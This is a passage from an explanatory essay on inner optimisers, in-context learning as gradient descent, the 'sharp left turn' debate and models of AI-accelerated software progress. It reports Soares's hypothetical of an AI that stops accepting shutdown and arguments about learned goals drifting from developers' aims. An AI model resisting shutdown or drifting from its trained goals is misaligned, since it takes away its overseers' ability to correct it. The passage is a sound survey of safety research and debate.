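Pressure towards simple networks also favours inner optimisers, because a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns through one long maze. A penalty on running time disfavours them. The network also needs enough capacity, and it helps if it can store intermediate results. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so half-built versions of the search must already lower the loss. Developers can reduce the pressure towards inner optimisers by programming a search into the system. Tasks that involve predicting people may increase that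 pressure, since people are optimisers. Language modelling meets several of these conditions, because text is extremely varied and people wrote most of it.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

The simplest inner learner needs only one attention layer. The layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score. It then adds the tokens' values, each weighted by that token's score. Standard transformers rescale the scores to be positive and sum to 1 before using them as weights, but linear attention skips this step.

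von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how to choose a linear attention layer's weights so that it carries out a step of gradient descent. Suppose a prompt contains *N* examples, each with an input *x* and a target *y*, and the learner fits the rule *y* = *wx*, starting from *w* = 0. If the loss is half the average squared error, one step of size η gives

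*w* = (η/*N*) × (*x*₁*y*₁ + … + *x*_N*y*_N)

To predict the target for a new input *q*, the learner multiplies *w* by *q*:

prediction = (η/*N*) × (*y*₁ × *x*₁*q* + … + *y*_N × *x*_N*q*)

This is the attention formula. The new input is the query, the example inputs are the keys, and their targets are the values. The layer gets the same answer as gradient descent without computing *w* explicitly.

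We can check this with the two examples used earlier, in which input 1 should give 3 and input 2 should give 6. Let the new input be 4:

| Example | Score (input × 4) | Target | Score × target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 → 6 | 8 | 6 | 48 |

The total is 60. With η = 0.4 and two examples, the layer multiplies it by 0.2 and predicts 12. Gradient descent with the same step size moves *w* from 0 to 0.2 × (3 + 12) = 3, which also predicts 12.

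Each additional layer performs another step of gradient descent. Each layer makes a prediction and also subtracts the part of each example's target that its step accounts for, so the next layer works on the remaining error. With η = 0.2, the first layer moves *w* to 1.5 and leaves targets of 1.5 and 3. The second layer adds 0.75 to *w*, which raises the prediction for an input of 4 from 6 to 9.

### What small transformers learned

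The construction shows that such weights exist. To test whether training would find them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on regression problems. Each problem had ten examples and a new random rule, so memorising answers was useless. The trained weights matched the construction apart from a change of scale that didn't affect the output. The layer had the same loss as one well-tuned gradient step, and both got worse in the same way on inputs outside the training range. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind can't do better.

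Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that these networks also shrank the inputs before each step, most strongly in the directions where the inputs varied most. For example, if the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, this shrinking might change the curvatures to 0.25 and 0.09, which cuts the condition number from 10 to less than 3. The networks had therefore learned a simple form of preconditioning. Networks with standard attention matched gradient descent less closely.

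Ordinary text doesn't put an input and its target in the same token, so the team also tried giving them as separate tokens. A two-layer network used its first layer to copy each target next to its input, which left only one layer for a gradient step. The network took about ten times as long to train.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained standard transformers with 1 to 16 layers and found that the algorithm changed with depth. One-layer networks most resembled a single step of gradient descent, but the match was loose. Networks with two to four layers behaved like ridge regression, which finds the exact minimum of the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Networks with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, which minimizes the squared error without a penalty. With noise added to the targets, the networks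 behaved like ridge regression with the penalty that Bayesian statistics recommends for that amount of noise.

The team also looked for the inner model itself, using probes, which are small networks trained to read a quantity from another network's internal activity. A probe could recover the sum of inputs times targets from about layer 7, and the fitted weights from about layer 12. A regression algorithm would calculate them in the same order. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a probe can also recover information that the network never uses.

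### Faster than gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that deeper transformers don't use gradient descent. They trained a 12-layer network on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples, and read a prediction from every layer. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer improved the prediction about as much as three steps of iterative Newton, a relative of the Newton–Schulz method used in Muon. Some layers improved it as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps would.

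Iterative Newton is fast because its error shrinks faster and faster. In the example above, the squared inputs sum to 5 and the inputs times targets sum to 15, so the best *w* is 15/5. The method finds 1/5 without dividing, by repeating

new *M* = 2*M* − *M* × 5 × *M*

Starting from *M* = 0.1, this gives 0.15, 0.1875, 0.1992 and 0.199997. In four rounds, *w* goes from 1.5 to 2.99995. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 halves the error each time, so four steps take *w* from 1.5 to only 2.91.

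The gap was much larger on data that varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the 12-layer transformer did as well as 21 rounds of iterative Newton. This is consistent with Nemirovski and Yudin's lower bounds, which apply to methods that use only gradients. A transformer also has access to the curvature, because it can compare all the examples with one another.

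Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with *k* + 8 layers can run *k* rounds of iterative Newton. Each layer of their trained network did the work of about three rounds, so the network probably used a different arrangement from the one in the proof. BFGS, another second-order method, matched the network's behavior about as well, and they claim only that the network used some second-order method. LSTMs trained on the same problems reached only about the accuracy of five Newton rounds. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that transformers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

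### Do language models work this way?

All of these networks trained only on regression problems, so every example rewarded a regression algorithm, whereas language models train on ordinary text. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that training on next-token prediction produces a gradient-based learner as a by-product. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) looked for signs of this in Meta's LLaMA-7B and found few.

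In one experiment, a model's answers differed depending on whether it saw up to eight labelled examples in a prompt or was trained on the same examples by gradient descent. Both its accuracy and the tokens it rated as likely were different. Fine-tuning on eight news articles gave 42 per cent accuracy, and reaching 69 per cent took 512 articles, while prompting did well with only a few. The order of the examples also mattered much more in a prompt. Order has no effect on full-batch gradient descent, and SGD and Adam were less sensitive to it than in-context learning was.

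One explanation is that the examples mainly specify the task. A model trained on millions of film reviews can already recognise a negative one, and needs the prompt only to learn that "foo" means negative. In-context learning would then look extremely efficient because most of the learning happened during training.

Shen and colleagues' other arguments are weaker. They note that von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs some weight matrices that are more than 99.99 per cent zeros, while LLaMA's are far denser. But many different weights produce the same gradient step, so dense matrices don't rule out gradient descent inside LLaMA. The comparison with fine-tuning covered only the whole model and one matrix at a time in two of its layers. They couldn't test every smaller model that might exist inside LLaMA, and they describe the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent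 as an open hypothesis.

More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer block, the context has exactly the same effect on the output as a small change to the block's weights. For example, suppose a weight is 2 and its input is 3, so the output is 6. If the context raises the input to 4, the output becomes 8, the same as if the input had stayed at 3 and the weight had been 8/3. The network never calculates this new weight. The paper also finds that, as the model reads more tokens, the equivalent weight changes behave like steps of gradient descent. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to more realistic blocks but tests it only on simple regression.

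The equivalence is weak evidence of learning, because it holds for any context, including gibberish. Evidence from behaviour is also ambiguous. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) compared in-context learning with standard classifiers trained on the same examples, and found that it resembled both gradient descent and nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the labels of the most similar examples and so requires no inner optimisation.

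### Building the learner in

Some researchers build a learner into the network on purpose. In 2024 Yu Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training layers, in which the layer's memory is a small model. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step that makes the small model better at predicting one version of the token from another, then uses the updated model to produce its output. Ordinary training determines what the two versions contain, and so shapes what the small model learns. On the earlier example, a layer with a step size of 0.2 would move *w* from 0 to 0.6 after the first pair and to 2.52 after the second. It would then predict 10.08 instead of 12 for an input of 4. In tests with up to 1.3 billion parameters, these layers kept improving as the context grew beyond 16,000 tokens, where Mamba, a rival architecture, stopped improving.

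*MesaNet* (2025) replaces the single step with a full solution. After every token, each layer finds the weights that best fit all the tokens so far, with a small penalty on large weights and less emphasis on older tokens. Without the penalty and the reduced emphasis, it would get *w* = 3 from the two pairs. The layer stores only two running sums, so unlike a transformer's, its memory doesn't grow with the length of the text. However, it needs extra computation because it has to solve a system of equations for each token.

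The extra optimisation brought little benefit in one of the paper's comparisons, which gives average accuracy on two groups of tests:

| Architecture | Tests that need longer context | Tests that need little context |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 42.2 | 48.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 40.8 | 49.7 |
| MesaNet | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Mamba2 | 39.0 | 49.2 |
| Transformer that sees only 4 tokens | 25.5 | 47.8 |

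Gated DeltaNet takes about one gradient step per token, yet it did as well as MesaNet, which computes the full solution. The transformer beat both on the tests that measure use of context. The other group of tests is weak evidence about inner learning, because a transformer that could see only four tokens scored nearly as well on them as the other models. MesaNet reached a lower loss than earlier architectures with fixed memory, so its advantage over them may be real but small.

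*Nested Learning* (2025), by researchers at Google, extends the idea to several speeds of learning. An ordinary transformer has two speeds. Its parameters change slowly during training and then stop, while its internal activity changes with every token. The paper treats these as two levels in a larger series. In its continuum memory system, some blocks of the network might update every few hundred tokens and others only after many thousands, so different blocks store recent details and lasting patterns. A model called Hope combines this memory with layers that learn how to change their own update rule. Google reported that Hope had a lower loss than transformers and recent recurrent models of the same size. This isn't a compute-equivalent gain, though, because updating parts of the network while it reads also takes computation.

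### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

The best evidence that networks can learn to search without being built to comes from games. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a hand-written program that searches through future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied the network alone, on puzzles with one clear best line of play. The researchers replaced the network's internal activity at one square with activity from a slightly different position, then measured how much the network's choice of move changed. Replacing the activity at squares involved in the best line's later moves had an unusually large effect. A simple probe of the network's internal activity could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

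The study did not test whether the network compares alternative lines of play or only follows one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a lot between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, because on some puzzles it works but learned habits override it.

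Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, gives a clearer case. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned only from rewards and had no planning program. They could read its plans from its internal activity, and changing those plans changed what it did. The plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, which a fixed set of memorised responses wouldn't explain.

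The Sokoban network comes closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition than the regression networks, because it appears to search for a plan. But it isn't running a learning algorithm, since it carries nothing over from one puzzle to the next. The regression networks do learn from data, but some may calculate the answer with a fixed formula instead of searching. Both kinds of network show that gradient descent can produce complicated algorithms that nobody programmed.

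### Layers, memory and compute

A network's depth limits how many steps an inner learner can take in one pass. A 100-layer network that runs one gradient step per layer couldn't complete the 2,000 steps that Fu and colleagues' harder problems required. Newton's method avoids this limit on regression, but not every problem has such a shortcut. A language model can get more passes by writing out intermediate steps. These written steps are one form of the stored results that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour inner optimisers.

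Memory limits the size of the inner model. In Fu and colleagues' experiments with 20 inputs, the narrowest networks that matched least squares had 32 numbers per token. LLaMA-7B has 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, enough to hold the weights of a linear rule with about 4,000 inputs. Akyürek and colleagues' construction for exact regression stores a table of correlations, which would take about 16 million numbers for that many inputs. Trained networks seem to use their memory more efficiently than the construction, but none could hold a separate inner model as large as itself.

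The computing budget is also small. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to read a million tokens, not counting the computation attention uses to compare tokens. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 30 million times as much. Much of the computation used for reading goes to understanding the text, so only part is available for learning.

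### Why a win on regression proves little

A learning algorithm inside a trained network can beat gradient descent on the kinds of tasks the network trained on, because training has already fitted it to them. Akyürek and colleagues trained each of their networks for 500,000 steps on linear problems whose weights were drawn at random from the same distribution. Gradient descent starts each new problem without that training. In the noiseless problems that *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced, least squares is the best possible estimator, so a network can match it but not improve on it. A textbook routine computes the least-squares solution to a problem with 20 inputs and 40 examples in about 20,000 multiplications.

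What a network learned in training can also make its internal learning rule work worse on unusual prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a learned rule can converge much faster than plain gradient descent by rescaling each direction for typical prompts. Suppose the curvature is usually 100 for one parameter and 1 for another. A rule that divides each gradient by the usual curvature solves such a problem in one step. If a new prompt reverses the two curvatures, the same rule raises the condition number from 100 to 10,000, and the error in the second parameter grows 99-fold with every step.

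Fu and colleagues' network had learned a more flexible method than this. They chose the steep directions at random for each problem, so no fixed rescaling would have worked, but the network still solved the problems. Its method was a good general one for linear regression. But gradient descent can also train networks to recognise images, write programs and play chess, with few changes to the update rule. To show that an inner learner was better in general, researchers would have to test both methods on unfamiliar kinds of task with the same data and compute, and also count the data and compute used to train the inner learner.

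## Could learning inside a model outpace the training that produced it?

The inner learners found so far work well only on problems like the ones they were trained on. Some AI safety researchers expect training to eventually produce a much more general inner learner. Their main evidence is that evolution, a slow process of trial and error, produced brains that learn far faster than genes change. How well this precedent applies to AI depends partly on how efficient gradient descent already is.

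### The argument from evolution

The argument has five steps:

1. Evolution changes a species through small genetic changes that spread over many generations. It selects for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an animal leaves behind, including through its relatives.
2. This process produced brains, which learn within a single lifetime.
3. People with much the same brains as their ancestors of 100,000 years ago developed farming, science and space travel. Evolution never selected anyone for skill at building rockets.
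4. People's aims come from drives such as hunger and sexual desire, which used to serve fitness fairly well. Their new abilities let them satisfy those drives in other ways, and they invented contraception.
5. Gradient descent is also a simple outer process that selects for a score. If it produces a fast and general inner learner, that learner's abilities could race ahead of training, and its aims could depart from the ones its developers trained for.

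In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the AI safety non-profit MIRI calls this last step the "sharp left turn". He expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than goals do. In his view, a system can learn to reason accurately from many different tasks, and progress on one helps with the rest, but nothing comparable pulls its goals towards those of its developers.

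Soares imagines a company that trains an AI system in games and simulations to follow instructions and accept being switched off, and the training seems to work. Later the system becomes able to reason well about situations far from its training, and it stops accepting shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal. The system doesn't have to redesign itself for this to happen, since people overtook other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

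Yudkowsky's version, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), adds that the mismatch between human behaviour and fitness appeared late and suddenly. People kept having many children long after they took up farming, so an observer a few thousand years ago would have seen little sign of it. Modern technology then removed many of the conditions that had tied behaviour to fitness at once, too quickly for evolution to respond. Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals, because a false belief leads to wrong predictions, which raise the loss, while a goal that happens to score well in training produces no error to correct.

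A weak outer process is supposed to make all this more likely. If it can't put much knowledge into a system directly, the best it can build is a compact learner. If it learns inefficiently, that learner has more room to outperform it. And if it is slow, it can't correct the learner's aims while they are changing. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly describes gradient descent as a simple optimiser that stumbles on answers that mostly work.

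### Pope's reply

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap came from a defect peculiar to evolution. Almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died, until culture let people pass some of it on. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to adjust the species' genes once. If only one part in 10,000 of what it learns reaches the next generation, that is still worth about 120,000 brain updates, so culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do. This calculation assumes that a brain update is worth as much as a generation of selection, which is only a guess, though Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more.

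Gradient descent doesn't have this defect. Each step directly changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the next step starts from the result. Pope therefore doesn't expect a comparable gap between learning inside a model and the training that produced it. To recreate one, a developer would have to give an inner learner billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, train it on an objective that leaves out human values, and let it run unsupervised. Pope adds that this would be a poor way to build a capable system. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning used 10 to 40 times as much compute on its inner loop as on its outer one, and a later paper got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

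Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply, the objection that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck than evolution. He answered that evolution is the only process we have seen produce a general intelligence, so it should count for more than theories about why AI will be different. But we can't tell from a single case which of its features caused the result, and Pope at least offers a specific mechanism. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope goes too far in concluding that evolution is no evidence at all. By that standard, we would have to discard almost any historical comparison once we understood how the earlier case worked.

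Another problem, raised by a reader of Pope's essay, is that farming societies rapidly pulled ahead of other human groups that already had culture, so the ability to pass on knowledge can't explain every jump.

Deployed language models also have a bottleneck much like evolution's. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares them to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories. The models keep what they learned in training, but what they learn in context mostly disappears when the conversation ends.

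Pope thinks AI progress could become very fast, either because AI systems do AI research or because they gather new training data for themselves. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human leap, since neither would suddenly release a learner orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He considers AI systems gathering their own data the riskier route, because a model's values depend more on its data than on its architecture or optimiser.

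### Byrnes and open-ended learning

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Byrnes compares the genome to a programmer's code and a human lifetime to the training run. In his story, a designer called Ev gives early humans a learning algorithm and a set of drives, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and then leaves them alone. If Ev came back today, she would see that people still like sweet food, but some take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Their discoveries would have given them options that didn't exist in her tests.

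Byrnes attributes those discoveries to a loop of generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, improved in a similar way because the rules of chess determine who won each game. Proof checkers similarly determine whether a formal mathematical proof is valid. But no program can check ideas in law, military strategy or philosophy, so people have to judge whether an idea makes sense, and this judgement improves with practice.

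When Byrnes wrote the review, he thought public AI models lacked the full loop. They could generate ideas and often judge them, but they could build on the results only within a context window, which he considers far more limited than changing the weights. AI models have since refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they can go beyond published knowledge. But a proof checker can select the correct ideas in that field, so the result doesn't show how well models could accumulate knowledge without one.

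The review also offers an explanation for why optimists and pessimists disagree about aims. Optimists such as Pope and Beren Millidge point out that knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Most people have no idea how to make a deadly virus, but they know they don't want anyone to make one. An AI system could learn such preferences long before it had the corresponding abilities. Byrnes finds this convincing when people review each new idea, because they can give feedback on it before the system goes further. He is more worried about a system that runs the loop by itself, since it may reach options that its developers never considered.

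Ev's story leaves out developers' ability to watch their systems and intervene, which is an important difference. Byrnes accepts that close supervision would matter, but expects people to eventually build systems that work without it. He also expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

His argument, unlike Soares's, doesn't require the inner learner to be more efficient than gradient descent. Even a fairly inefficient learner could end up far from the state in which its developers tested it, if it kept what it learned and had enough time.

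### One million tokens and 30 trillion

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 30 trillion tokens and can then read a million tokens at once in its context. The training text is 30 million times as long as the context. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, roughly what a child surrounded by talk hears in three weeks.

Training sets about 200 gigabytes of weights in the model, at two bytes each, and a full context adds about 4 megabytes of text. Humans have nearly the opposite balance between what they inherit and what they learn. At one byte each, the brain's connections would take up more than 100,000 times as much space as the genome, so most of what an adult knows has to come from learning within a lifetime.

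A better algorithm couldn't make up this difference for general knowledge. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, so a full context holds no more than about 2 megabytes of information. The inner learner could still draw new conclusions from information it already has, as the mathematicians in the locked building do.

On a narrow topic, the context can have the advantage. If all million tokens are about one topic, we can calculate how much more the inner learner would have to get from each token to learn as much about it as training did:

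| Topic's share of the training text | Training tokens on the topic | Efficiency advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 30 trillion | 30 million |
| One token in a million | 30 million | 30 |
| One token in 30 million | 1 million | 1 |
| One token in a billion | 30,000 | 0.03 |

For the rarest topic, such as one company's private software, the inner learner could be 30 times less efficient than gradient descent and still learn as much about it. The calculation is rough because it treats all tokens on a topic as equally useful and leaves out what training teaches indirectly.

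### Four ways an inner learner could win

If gradient descent is close to the limit of what any method can learn from given data and compute, an inner learner can't gain much from being a better algorithm. To outpace training, it would need more relevant data, more compute or lasting memory.

The table shows that relevant data alone can be enough, though only for rare topics. More compute could come from letting the model think longer or running many copies. Training the model above takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One copy writing 100 tokens a second would need more than 28,000 years to use that much, but a million copies would need about ten days.

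Lasting memory would let the copies build on one another's work, much as culture lets people do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes something similar in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where billions of human-like minds run on servers and can copy and merge what they learn. Suppose a million copies each read 30 million tokens a day. Together they would read as much text every day as the original training run contained, but without lasting memory they would lose what they learned from it.

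That waste resembles the bottleneck Pope found in evolution, but it is smaller. Over six months the copies would read about 180 training runs' worth of text, much of it repetitive, whereas the difference in Pope's calculation was 100,000-fold. Keeping the lessons by training on all that text with gradient descent would also use as much compute every day as the entire original run.

With large headroom, the inner learner could also outpace training by using a better algorithm. Thirtyfold greater efficiency would let it match training on the second topic in the table, and a more efficient way to absorb the copies' experience would reduce the resources needed each day. But even with very large headroom, it would still need memory that carries over between contexts. A learner as data-efficient as a person would need 40 to 530 full contexts to take in as many words as a 20-year-old has, by Frank's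 estimates. If each context began from nothing, the learner would never get past the equivalent of a person's first few weeks.

There is some evidence that a model gains more from a small amount of experience by keeping it in context than by updating its weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter model a series of related tasks, such as fixing faults in one software project or correcting queries to one database. They scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. Without learning, the model succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. Keeping transcripts of earlier attempts in its context raised this to 49.4 per cent, a larger gain than either of two weight-updating methods achieved alone. Combining the transcripts with reinforcement learning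 gave the best result, 51.6 per cent.

So learning in context gained more from the same attempts than gradient descent did, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to gradient descent. The reinforcement learning method used only a reward for each attempt, while the context contained everything that had happened. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, and each environment had just 21 to 44 tasks. In another experiment they cite, on following instructions in an adversarial setting, weight updates did better than context.

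The two kinds of learning also changed the model's behaviour in different ways. With transcripts in its context, the model looked up less information and finished sooner, but it often skipped checks that the new task required. Reinforcement learning restored many of those checks. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that weight updates can teach a model to use its memory better, which would make the two methods more complementary than competing.

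### Memory in deployed systems

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in January 2026 that developers freeze the weights of leading models when they release them. If a model learned from every user, malicious users could teach it to behave badly, and even well-meaning ones could cause it to lose earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Developers can still train a later version on what users did. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* observes that deployed models are often no better on their 500th day of use than on their first.

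Most current attempts at continual learning (learning after release) therefore don't change the model's weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field mostly treats the problem as managing context. A model can write notes for later sessions, or summarise its work when the context fills up and continue from the summary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that newer models use such notes better. For example, Claude ignored an irrelevant note, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 kept bringing it up.

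Notes can already produce large gains. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with frozen weights an external memory of verdicts and corrections from earlier work. With Mistral Large, the agents succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection, and they solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed.

Byrnes doubts that notes could ever support the kind of learning he worries about. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he proposes training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its context. To understand eigenvectors, the model first has to understand matrices and matrix multiplication. Because its weights are frozen, it must work all of this out again for every token it writes, within the number of steps its layers allow.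 Its own notes would be as hard to follow as the textbook. A student's brain, by contrast, changes over weeks of study until the textbook makes sense.

A commenter replied that the model could write explanations suited to how it processes text, so that its early layers could pick up an idea that previously took many steps to reach. Reinforcement learning could train this skill. The commenter also doubted that AI research requires anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because models already know the relevant fields from training. Nobody has run the experiment, so the limits of learning from notes remain uncertain.

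Other researchers are trying to update the weights during use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets a model change some of its weights as it reads, using an objective designed to improve next-token prediction. The paper lists poor compatibility with existing architectures and heavy computing requirements among the barriers to earlier versions of this idea. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, trains a separate network to produce a small weight update directly from a document, without the usual fine-tuning. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Google's Hope, whose parts learn at different speeds, hasn't solved forgetting either.

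Weights that change after release would also undermine safety tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so new learning could gradually overwrite it. A model that refused to write malware during testing might no longer refuse months later. According to the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), many alignment methods have a similar weakness because they assume the underlying model stays the same. Memory outside the weights makes this problem easier to manage, since developers can read and delete a model's notes.

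## How would the remaining room change the speed of AI progress?

If AI systems took over AI research, the remaining room would limit how much they could improve through better software alone. It would have less effect on the initial speed of progress. Whether progress then sped up or slowed down would depend mainly on how quickly new ideas got harder to find.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treated this as a question about returns on investment, namely whether each improvement a mind makes to itself helps it enough to find the next one, which is harder to find. Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, economic growth and human evolution to argue that returns needn't fall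 sharply, and thought an explosion might last anywhere from seconds to years. More recent models use data from machine learning instead.

### The growth equation

Forethought's model, by Davidson and Houlden, begins when AI systems take over all of an AI company's research. The company's hardware then stays the same, so only its software can improve:

*dS*/*dt* = *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(1−β)

*S* is the level of software, *R* is research effort, and *a* is a constant. In this model, software improves faster when more research goes into it, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is below 1 because people or AI systems working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

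Research effort combines labour, *L*, with the computing power available for experiments, *C*. Leaving out constants:

*R* = *L*^α × *C*^(1−α)

AI systems do all the work, so *L* rises in proportion to *S*, while *C* stays fixed. Software doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

The middle estimates are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β. With these values, doubling the software doubles the labour, which multiplies research effort by 2^0.5, or 1.41, and the pace of discovery by 2^0.3, or 1.23. Ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.25, or 0.84. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 1.035, so the next doubling takes about 3 per cent less time.

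The returns to software research, *r*, summarise this balance:

*r* = λα / β = 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2

The parameter *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. With a constant *r* above 1, the equation gives infinitely good software after a finite time, so the model also needs a ceiling.

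### How r falls towards the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden assume that every doubling of software lowers *r* by the same amount, until *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, *r* falls to 1 after one sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, and progress begins to slow. Their range for headroom is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, so acceleration would end after about 1 order of magnitude at the low end, 1.8 at the midpoint of 11, and 2.7 at the high end.

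Even before then, progress wouldn't accelerate much. At its peak it would be about 1.2, 1.3 or 1.5 times as fast as at the start, depending on the headroom. Most of the speed comes from the switch to AI researchers, which in the model immediately multiplies the pace of software progress by 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

To see how headroom and *r* interact, we can run the published equations with middle values for everything else. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and accounts for half of AI progress, so a year of ordinary progress is worth eight doublings. They also treat one order of magnitude of headroom as a year of ordinary progress. The table shows how many years of ordinary progress would happen in the first year:

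| Starting *r* | 6 orders of magnitude left | 11 left | 16 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 2.4 | 5.8 | 10 | 15 |

When *r* starts at 0.6, headroom makes almost no difference, because progress slows long before it nears the ceiling. When *r* starts at 2.4, AI systems use up nearly all the headroom within the year, so the amount of headroom largely determines total progress. At the middle value of 1.2, ten more orders of magnitude of headroom raise the first year's progress by only half. The size of the initial jump has a larger effect. With 11 orders of magnitude left and *r* at 1.2, a twofold jump gives 1.1 years of progress, and a 32-fold jump gives between six and seven.

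Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from their ranges, including 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*. In about 60 per cent of runs, at least three years of progress took place within one year, and in about 20 per cent at least ten years did. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers. The 20 per cent estimate depends heavily on headroom, because ten years of progress needs at least ten orders of magnitude of headroom, as well as an *r* that stays high. The 60 per cent estimate depends more on the initial jump and on *r*, since even the lowest headroom allows three years of progress.

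### How headroom affects the estimate of r

Davidson and Houlden also use headroom to estimate *r*. They start with research on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They raise this figure because better training also makes models more capable and because the figure leaves out improvements made after training, then lower it to 1.7 because compute would no longer be growing. Finally, they assume that about ten orders of magnitude of efficiency gains remain today and that AI progress will use up three of them by 2030, which lowers *r* by about 0.5, to 1.2.

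If only five orders of magnitude remained today, the same step would lower *r* to about 0.7, and progress would slow from the start. With 20 left, *r* would be about 1.4. Less headroom therefore means both less total progress and a lower chance of any acceleration.

Assuming that *r* falls steadily is convenient, but there is little evidence for it. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns could instead collapse far from the ceiling, or hold up until software is within an order of magnitude of it. If *r* stayed at 1.2 for the first ten of 11 orders of magnitude, the pace of progress would grow 16-fold, and those ten orders of magnitude would take about ten months. If *r* fell steadily, software would improve by only 4.4 orders of magnitude in the first year. The speed of progress therefore depends on how soon the remaining room becomes difficult to use, as well as on how much is left.

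### Can research speed up without more experiments?

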